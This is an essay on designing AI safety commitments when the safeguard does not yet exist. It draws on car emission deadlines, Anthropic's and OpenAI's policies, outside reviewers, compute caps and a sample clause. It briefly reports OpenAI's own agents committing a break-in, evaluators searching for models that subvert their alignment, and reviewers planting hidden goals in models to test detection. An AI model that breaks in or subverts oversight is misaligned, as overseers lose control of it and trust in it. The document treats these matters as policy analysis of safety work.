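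Companies might also agree to slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models rival AI companies that can race or keep to a safer pace. Racing is always an equilibrium, meaning no company gains by slowing down alone. Keeping to the safer pace can also be an equilibrium, but only if the risk of disaster is high enough compared with the profits from racing.

How quickly companies can detect cheating also matters. Suppose they agree to work at half speed, but one secretly works at full speed for six months before the others notice. It gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work, and keeps it even if the others then work at full speed too.

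### Five conditions

Both the theory and the car cases suggest that a deadline works best under five conditions.

| Condition | US limits for 1975 (hydrocarbons, carbon monoxide) | California's 1990 rule | Protecting model weights from states | Showing that a model has no dangerous goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The science is near | Yes, but converters were unproven | No, good batteries were well over a decade away | Mostly, with some research problems | No |
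| Success can be measured | Yes | Yes for emissions, but sales depended on buyers | Partly, by simulated attacks | No agreed measure |
| Outside suppliers profit | Yes | Yes, until they doubted the rule | They could, if companies place orders | Few so far |
| Companies believe the threat | For the first few years | Briefly | Weakly | Weakly |
| Harm during a delay is tolerable | Yes | Yes | Depends on what a thief could do with the model | Perhaps not |

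In the worked example, the result depends heavily on how far away the science is. If research raises the chance of success only from 20 percent to 40 percent, the probability of a penalty multiplied by its size must exceed 13 for the research to be worthwhile. A shutdown is a penalty of only 10, so research would not be worthwhile even if the company were certain that the government would act. This somewhat supports Karnofsky's argument that people work harder on targets they think they can reach.

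Nitrogen oxides are a good test, because the law, agency and companies were the same as for the other two pollutants, but the necessary sensors and electronics were not ready. The successes outside the car industry also seem to have needed only technology fairly close to what already existed. Lee and colleagues cite the scrubbers that remove sulphur from power-station smoke and the replacement of CFCs in aerosols, which led to new, cheaper pumps.

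A regulator that requires only technology that is almost ready may miss something better. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation in the United States*, a review of research on many industries, finds some evidence that strict, disruptive rules lead to more radical innovation, while gradually rising standards lead to small improvements. It also finds the overall effect unclear when companies have to innovate to comply. California's rule was disruptive and encouraged battery research, but the cars arrived long after the deadline.

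Measurement matters because a company may pass a vague test without having the technique. If it had an even chance of passing this way, its expected penalty would be only 5 even if enforcement were certain, which is too little to make research worthwhile. The company may then spend money on looking good on the test instead of on research. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* distinguishes visible compliance from evidence that outsiders can check, and both from an actual reduction in harm. In the car cases, all three largely matched because a machine measured the pollutant that Congress wanted to reduce.

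*AI Regulation*, a law review essay, argues that there is no technical consensus on the standards and metrics that AI rules would need, and no clear path to one. This is a strong objection to a deadline for proving that a model has good goals. It is much weaker against a deadline for security or resistance to jailbreaks, because a regulator could hire skilled attackers and see how far they got.

Outside suppliers can show a regulator what an industry could achieve when the industry's own companies have reason not to. In Yao's model, carmakers gain by underinvesting because the regulator does not know what they could achieve. Engelhard wanted to sell catalysts, so it had a strong reason to show the EPA that they worked. Chip designers and security companies could likewise show regulators how well model weights can be protected, especially if a law guaranteed them a market.

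It is harder to see who would sell evidence about a model's goals. Researchers need access to the most advanced models, which the developers control. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that companies tend to do too little safety research because it has high upfront costs and much of the benefit goes to others. Requiring AI companies to insure one another through a jointly owned insurer would in effect make them share the cost of research.

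Sharing research could also make it easier for companies to jointly hold back new technology, as the Justice Department had accused carmakers of doing before 1969. Puller thinks joint ventures are less dangerous when members can also do research on their own. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Unocal researched cleaner petrol independently while much of the industry ran a joint project.

Companies are more likely to believe a threat if carrying it out would do little damage. California's interim standard for 1975 was believable because companies could meet it. Each postponement of the full national limits made those limits less believable. The threats in most of the AI commitments are among the less believable ones, because the company that would suffer from the threat also decides whether to carry it out.

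The last condition is that the risk is worth taking, because even a good deadline can fail. A few more years of dirtier air were tolerable, but if a very capable AI model escaped its developer's control, or a hostile state stole it, the harm might be impossible to undo.

A threat to shut a company down is also harder to believe when the harm from letting it carry on is tolerable. In the example, the government relents because carrying on does harm worth 10 and a shutdown does harm worth 12. If carrying on did harm worth 15, the government would shut the company down, and the company would know it. The possibility of a catastrophe should therefore make a threat against AI companies more believable than the one against carmakers. But it will do so only if decision-makers are convinced of the danger, and Anthropic found that ambiguous test results persuaded hardly anyone outside the company.

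### Where the comparison with cars fails

The carmakers' deadline was a fixed date, but an AI company's deadline comes when it reaches a dangerous capability, which may happen early or never. Suppose the company in the example expects only a 50 percent chance of reaching that capability within its planning period. It pays for the research either way, but half the time it needs neither the technique nor a shutdown. Research is then worth its cost only if the government is at least about 97 percent likely to carry out its threat. If the capability arrives early, the research may also be unfinished. If the research has raised the chance of success only to 50 percent by then, it is not worth its cost even when the government is certain to act.

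Unlike the carmakers, an AI company can move its own deadline by slowing the work that makes its models more capable, which gives its safety researchers more time. A warning that a threshold is near would be a good reason to do this, but slowing down costs the company money long before anyone can accuse it of breaking a promise.

Stopping should also hurt an AI company less than a carmaker. A carmaker that could not sell its new models might have had to stop production, but an AI company that holds back its next model can keep selling the current one. OpenAI delayed Astra without closing its business, so a threat to delay a model is easier to believe than a threat to close General Motors. The difference shrinks as a delay gets longer and customers move to competitors' better models.

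The 1970 limits applied to every new car sold in the United States, including imports such as Toyotas. A national AI law can control which models companies sell in the country, but it cannot stop a foreign developer from building a dangerous model or publishing its weights. For some risks, such as an engineered pandemic, the model's country of origin would make little difference.

Finally, a single deadline for protection against misuse would never be enough, because attackers learn and a filter that stops today's jailbreaks may fail next year. The engineers who developed the catalytic converter faced no adversary, so they could solve the problem once and then improve the solution.

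### What writers on AI make of the idea

Few writers on AI discuss technology forcing by name, but several propose something similar. *The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits*, a post on LessWrong, argues that voluntary policies are failing under competitive pressure and that the missing "forcing function" is an outside body that can block a release. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no US law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks.

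Federal testing is currently voluntary under a June 2026 executive order (Hoover Institution, 2026). Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues that companies can leave such an arrangement at any time and that the federal testing centre's $15 million budget is too small. It recommends that the government vet models and keep any that fail off the market.

These proposals would make the threat more credible, but they would help less when the science is far off or measurement is poor. An auditor can block a model that lacks a known safeguard, but if nobody knows how to build the safeguard, the auditor will have to block every model above the threshold or accept a weaker standard. If it gives way because a shutdown would be too expensive, it has the same problem as the government in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, which says it won't protect houses built there but does so once they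 are built.

Formal models of AI regulation also suggest that rules can be too strict or too weak. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), moderate safety requirements lead an AI provider to invest more, but very strict ones may drive it out of the market. Subsidies can also raise investment. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) considers a general-purpose developer and the specialists who adapt its model. Weak rules that bind only the specialists can make the product less safe than no rules at all, while suitable standards that bind both can act as a commitment device and make the product safer and better.

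AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* favours tax credits and government purchasing before mandates, since AI does not yet have an equivalent of the three-point seat belt for a law to require. It also points out that some organisations that handle dangerous technology developed a strong safety culture before regulators made them. These incentives avoid the problem of threats that companies don't believe, but they rely on companies wanting the reward. A subsidy could easily pay for research on a safeguard that a company then finds too inconvenient to use.

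*Building Technology to Drive AI Governance* argues that better measurement and lower costs often make regulation possible, rather than resulting from it. In its example, infrared imaging made methane leaks from oil and gas operations measurable from space, and the European Union then required satellite-verified standards for imported fuel.

Congress forced catalytic converters into production before carmakers were ready, but Houdry had already built one, and regulators could already measure exhaust. Researchers have no agreed way to measure evidence about a model's goals, so a deadline for developing and testing a measure would probably achieve more than a deadline for models to pass it.

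## How can a commitment be written when the safeguard is unknown?

A company that cannot yet describe a safeguard can still commit to when it will start looking for one, how much it will spend, who will judge the result and what it will give up in the meantime. Outsiders can check these promises long before the safeguard exists.

### Earlier warning

If the research will take years, the commitment should take effect years before a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 policy provided some warning, because its tests were meant to come back positive before a model reached the dangerous level. Anthropic measured the gap in "effective compute", roughly the computing power a developer would have needed to train the same model with older methods. It aimed for a sixfold buffer, which a developer could cross by doubling its computing power and making its methods three times as efficient. Anthropic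 planned to test a model each time its effective compute quadrupled.

If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a sixfold buffer lasts log 6 ÷ log g years. That is about 9 months at tenfold growth and 15.5 months at fourfold growth. The warning could be much shorter in practice, because a model might fall just short of triggering one test and then quadruple its effective compute before the next, leaving only a 1.5-fold buffer.

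Current estimates suggest growth of tenfold or more. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, shows that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Three estimates quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* put the additional gain from better methods at roughly three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold for that gain, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

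| Yearly growth in effective compute | Sixfold buffer lasts | Time left if a model quadruples between tests | Buffer needed for two years' warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 15.5 months | 3.5 months | 16-fold |
| 10-fold | 9.3 months | 2.1 months | 100-fold |
| 15-fold (computing power 5, methods 3) | 7.9 months | 1.8 months | 225-fold |
| 50-fold (computing power 5, methods 10) | 5.5 months | 1.2 months | 2,500-fold |

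The estimate in the last row may be too pessimistic. Some of the measured gains from better methods appear only when computing power grows too, so multiplying the two may count the same progress twice. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

Anthropic expected security for ASL-4, two levels above its models of the time, to need "multiple years of advance planning". The sixfold buffer is far shorter than that in every row. The policy allowed for a larger buffer at higher levels but did not set one. Anthropic designed the sixfold buffer to keep a model from overshooting while staff ran their tests, and relied on the pause for the remaining time the research would need.

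A hundredfold buffer would give two years' warning if growth were tenfold a year, but it would also trigger warnings for models that are plainly not dangerous. The 2023 policy treated such false alarms as mistakes to correct. If a warning came too early and the model was not close to the next level, Anthropic would write new tests and continue training. This was sensible when every warning stopped training, because a false alarm would halt it needlessly.

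A commitment can have two triggers. The first would only start the slow work on the safeguard, such as hiring researchers and ordering specialised chips, and the second would stop training. A false alarm at the first trigger would waste some research money but wouldn't stop training. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are a step in this direction, although they require a plan rather than spending.

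Early warnings can also fail because nobody knows how a test score translates into effective compute. To test whether a model could act alone, Anthropic listed five sample tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, and it set off the warning if it passed half the tasks. Anthropic chose the 50 percent threshold to create the buffer, but did not show that a model at that threshold would need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

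### Promising effort instead of results

A company that can't guarantee it will invent a safeguard can still commit resources to looking for one. The best-known promise of this kind is OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), which announced a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised to spend 20 percent of "the compute we've secured to date" on the problem over four years, and aimed to solve the core technical challenges in the same period.

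OpenAI planned to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher and run it on a very large scale. To check that the system was aligned, OpenAI would search automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them. OpenAI defined success as providing evidence and arguments that convinced machine learning and safety researchers that the problem was solved.

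Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never received anything close to 20 percent. It got a much smaller amount through OpenAI's ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for more. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not comment, but Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a later *New Yorker* investigation that put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it, after Leike and his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, left.

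The wording made the promise easy to break. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20 percent. The figure could have meant 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. Under the second reading, nobody could have shown that OpenAI was behind until the final year. The team also depended on Sutskever's influence to get its share, and it lost that influence when he stopped working at OpenAI after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman.

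The promise would have lost value even if OpenAI had kept it, because the 20 percent referred to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total grew 2.5-fold a year, 20 percent of the 2023 amount would be 1.3 percent of the total three years later.

These are mostly drafting mistakes that a better promise could fix. It could specify a share of all the computing power the company uses each quarter, require an auditor to publish the figure, and add any shortfall to the next quarter's amount. GovAI similarly suggested that Anthropic set a minimum level of staffing or investment for the safety goals in its Roadmap.

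Safety research is harder to define. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that progress on alignment has usually been closely tied to general progress in AI. His examples are training models on people's feedback, which was key to building the first AI assistants, and monitoring a model's written reasoning, which became possible through research that made models better at reasoning. A company could therefore honestly count much of its ordinary product research towards a safety quota.

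OpenAI's four-year period ends in July 2027. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

### Interim standards and dated milestones

A commitment can include an interim standard, such as California's 1975 emission limits, that requires whatever protection is possible now. It can also include milestones, such as those in Anthropic's Roadmap, that set dates for the steps towards the full safeguard.

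One argument for interim standards comes from David Schoenbrod, a law professor who had worked as an environmental lawyer to put the 1970 Clean Air Act into effect and later decided the act was a mistake. *Goals Statutes or Rules Statutes* (Schoenbrod, 1982) distinguishes laws that set a goal from laws that tell people what to do. Most of the act set goals, with the limits on new cars an exception. It promised healthy air by certain dates but left the EPA and the states to decide who had to cut pollution, so its supporters could take credit for clean air without taking responsibility for the costs. Schoenbrod wanted Congress itself to set emission limits for major industries, even if they were cruder than those experts might design.

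In Schoenbrod's sense, a promise to keep risk acceptable is a goal, while a requirement to record everything a model does as an agent is a rule, which a company can follow today even if it turns out not to be enough.

Interim standards can also become permanent. For instance, the relaxed American limit on nitrogen oxides stayed in force for thirteen years after cars in California had met the original limit. To prevent this, a commitment can set a date when the interim standard expires and a stricter one automatically replaces it, much as the bans in the 1984 waste law did.

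Milestones let outsiders see that a project is late while there is still time to act. But a series of milestones is less likely to stay on schedule than any one of them. If a safeguard needs four successive steps, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of finishing on time, the chance that all four do is only 41 percent.

Companies also tend to choose milestones they can control. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the leading American AI companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews. A company can meet the December date by signing a contract. Hiring auditors does not create safeguards, though the auditors may later find that some are missing.

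### Independent review

A company with a finished model to sell is badly placed to judge whether a new safeguard works. An outside reviewer could do this instead, as California's battery panels did for the state's regulator. In a proposal for US law, Anthropic (2026) recommends that large developers regularly engage at least one evaluator with no financial interest in them. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models and publish its own view of the risks.

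Until recently, reviewers had much less freedom than this. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose. These arrangements protect trade secrets, but readers cannot tell what a company would have refused to let the reviewer publish.

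In November OpenAI began letting outside researchers work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the participants. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. Apollo will also study whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt, and it may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception, which comes closest to assessing whether a technique is ready.

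Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to run the pilot, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's commitment.

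A company that chooses its own reviewer can also look for a lenient one. Suppose there are five qualified reviewers, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of approving a safeguard that does not work. A company that can try all five has a 67 percent chance of finding one that approves. If someone else assigns the reviewer at random, the chance is 20 percent. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones. It also suggests paying evaluators from a common fund and making their staff wait before taking jobs at AI companies.

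Even an independent reviewer cannot measure something that nobody knows how to measure. Pachocki writes that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model's values carry over to situations unlike its training, and are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. A reviewer of a safeguard against dangerous goals might therefore have to report that it cannot tell whether the safeguard works, and the commitment needs to specify what happens in that case.

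### A fee or a limit on scale

A company might pay a fee to continue without the safeguard instead of stopping. Suppose releasing a model six months early is worth $6 billion to its developer. The developer would pay a fee of $500 million a month, which totals $3 billion, but would wait if the fee were $1.5 billion a month, which totals $9 billion. A government is more likely to collect a fee than to close a company, and it could spend the money on the missing research.

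The fee has to be high enough, and California's fine for each electric car a carmaker fell short of its quota was too low. Anthropic proposes that penalties for skipping required evaluations or failing to publish a safety framework rise with repeated violations and a company's worldwide revenue. It also lists fines for releasing a model with inadequately controlled risks.

Fees suit harm that builds up gradually. One more dirty car makes the air slightly worse, and a fee can roughly match that damage. But a single release of an AI model could cause enormous and permanent harm, and the developer might be unable to pay for even a small part of it. So a fee works better as a penalty for a late security audit than as the condition for training a model that nobody knows how to control.

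A limit on scale lets work continue at a size people can manage. OpenAI set such a limit in August 2026, when it held back its largest training run for Astra and continued with smaller ones.

A fixed limit on computing power weakens as training methods improve. Suppose a government caps training at a tenth of the computing power that a dangerous model needs today. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer could train that model under the cap in about two years. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computing power needed to match an existing level of ability has been falling 16- to 60-fold a year. At that rate the cap would last only seven to ten months. Anthropic's proposal covers developers of models that need more than 10²⁵ operations to train, but Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capabilities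 may eventually have to replace this one.

A cap on computing power may work better than these figures suggest. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at a very small scale, and 26 times as efficient at thirty times that scale. If many improvements help more at larger scales, a company that cannot increase its computing power will also gain less from better methods. But the experiment used far less computing power than a leading model does, and much recent progress may have come from better training data, which a cap would not affect.

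### Promises that depend on rivals

A company can make its promise to adopt a safeguard, or to stop, conditional on its rivals doing the same. This answers the most common objection to pausing, that careless competitors would take the lead.

Much depends on which safeguards the company starts with. GovAI observes that Anthropic's old policy started with strong safeguards that the company could weaken if rivals lacked them, while the new one starts with weaker safeguards that the company strengthens if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two policies might lead to the same result if companies knew what their rivals were doing. But companies keep much of this secret, and when the evidence about rivals is unclear, the company keeps the safeguards it started with, which are weaker under the new policy.

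A conditional promise is also less likely to take effect when more rivals must join it. If a promise takes effect only when all five of a company's rivals have made it, and each is 90 percent likely to do so, the promise has a 59 percent chance of taking effect. If four out of five are enough, the chance rises to 92 percent, but the company that stays out may well be the most reckless one.

Companies copy one another's promises. Altman offered access to outside evaluators in September 2026 after Anthropic had made the same pledge. But the pilot that followed shows that a company can match a rival's announcement more easily than its actions. Companies also don't necessarily slow down together. According to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic saw no need to pause when OpenAI paused some of its training in August. Anthropic's decision may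 have been reasonable, since OpenAI was responding to a break-in by its own agents and a finding about its own model.

When companies sign an agreement at the same time, none of them has to go first. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed voluntary commitments that President Trump published on 29 September. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls, which is the basis for the companies' agreement to hire auditors. All six signatories are American, so the accord does nothing about a Chinese developer that continues without safeguards.

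### A ban until someone shows that it is safe

The strictest option is to forbid the technology until the safeguard exists. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

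This puts the burden of proof on developers, who may not continue if the evidence is unclear. Most other designs would let them continue. The condition for lifting the ban is also hard for one company to manipulate. It resembles the test OpenAI set itself in 2023, when it said it would have to convince other researchers.

The statement is a short public appeal, so it does not specify how anyone would measure a consensus or public support, or who would decide. If scientists disagreed for decades, the ban might last as long as California's ban on reactors has. A developer also cannot be sure before training a model whether it will be superintelligent, so a law would need some substitute, such as a limit on computing power or test scores.

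Pachocki's view of alignment research suggests that a ban could also delay the evidence needed to lift it, if progress on safety usually comes from work on more capable models. But researchers already have many unsolved safety problems to work on in current models, and the ban would apply only to far more capable systems.

The companies' proposals don't go this far. Pachocki wants frameworks like OpenAI's and Anthropic's to become widely mandated "safety bars for continued development", which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. In the meantime, he expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. Anthropic suggests licensing evaluators rather than models, and describes an agency that could stop a developer from releasing further models until it corrected a violation. To prevent abuse of this power, the agency might have to go to court first, and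 could act only on a short list of violations.

The agency could act if the required reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified, lacked independence, or had too little time or access, or if a review found a significant risk of catastrophe. But it would not clearly be a violation if a competent evaluator with full access concluded that nobody can tell how large the risk is, which is the most likely finding when a safeguard is missing. A law that required developers to submit a safety case and wait for a regulator to accept it would cover this situation, but it would also let the regulator stop the industry for a long time.

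### A sample clause

The following clause is an illustration, not a quotation from any policy or law. It concerns evidence that a model has no dangerous goals and combines several of the designs above.

> A model meets the early trigger if it can complete, without help, half of a set of research projects that would each take a skilled person a month. It meets the main trigger if it can do the same with projects that would each take a year. If the results are unclear, the company treats the trigger as met. As a safeguard, the company must convince outside reviewers, chosen at random by a government agency from a list of qualified organisations, that the model would not undermine people's control over it or its successors. As part of the evidence, the company must find all of 20 dangerous goals that the reviewers have secretly trained into copies of the model. From the early trigger, the company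 spends at least 10 percent of the computing power it uses each quarter on developing this evidence, and an auditor publishes the figure. From the main trigger until the reviewers accept the evidence, the company must halt some work: it may not train a more capable model or use its models to develop their successors. It may keep selling its current products and continue safety research in isolated systems. If the reviewers have not published a detailed standard within a year of the early trigger, the halt begins then. The company may make this clause stricter at any time, but may relax it only with the reviewers' consent and six months' public notice. It may also end the halt, but not the spending or the review, if fewer than four of its five largest rivals have accepted the same clause.

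If a company published this clause only as its own policy, its board could still repeal it, regardless of the fourth part. To bind the company, the clause would have to be part of a law, licence or contract that someone else could enforce.

The warning might also be too short. If the length of project that models can complete doubled every four months, they would go from the early trigger, a month-long project, to the main one, a year-long project, in about 14 months. The tests would be slow and expensive, and their results would be open to argument. For example, METR's measurement of Sol on a set of software tasks depended heavily on how METR chose to treat the results.

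A method that misses one hidden goal in seven would still find 20 out of 20 about 5 percent of the time. Goals that reviewers plant may also be easier to find than goals that develop by accident during training. The reviewers would have to decide how much this matters, and the clause includes no rule for deciding.

Any two of the five rivals could release the company from the halt by refusing to sign. Without that provision, the company would be less likely to accept the clause. If four rivals signed but the reviewers were never satisfied, the halt would have no end date. The company could then resume only if the reviewers agreed to relax the clause, and they would come under heavy pressure to do so.
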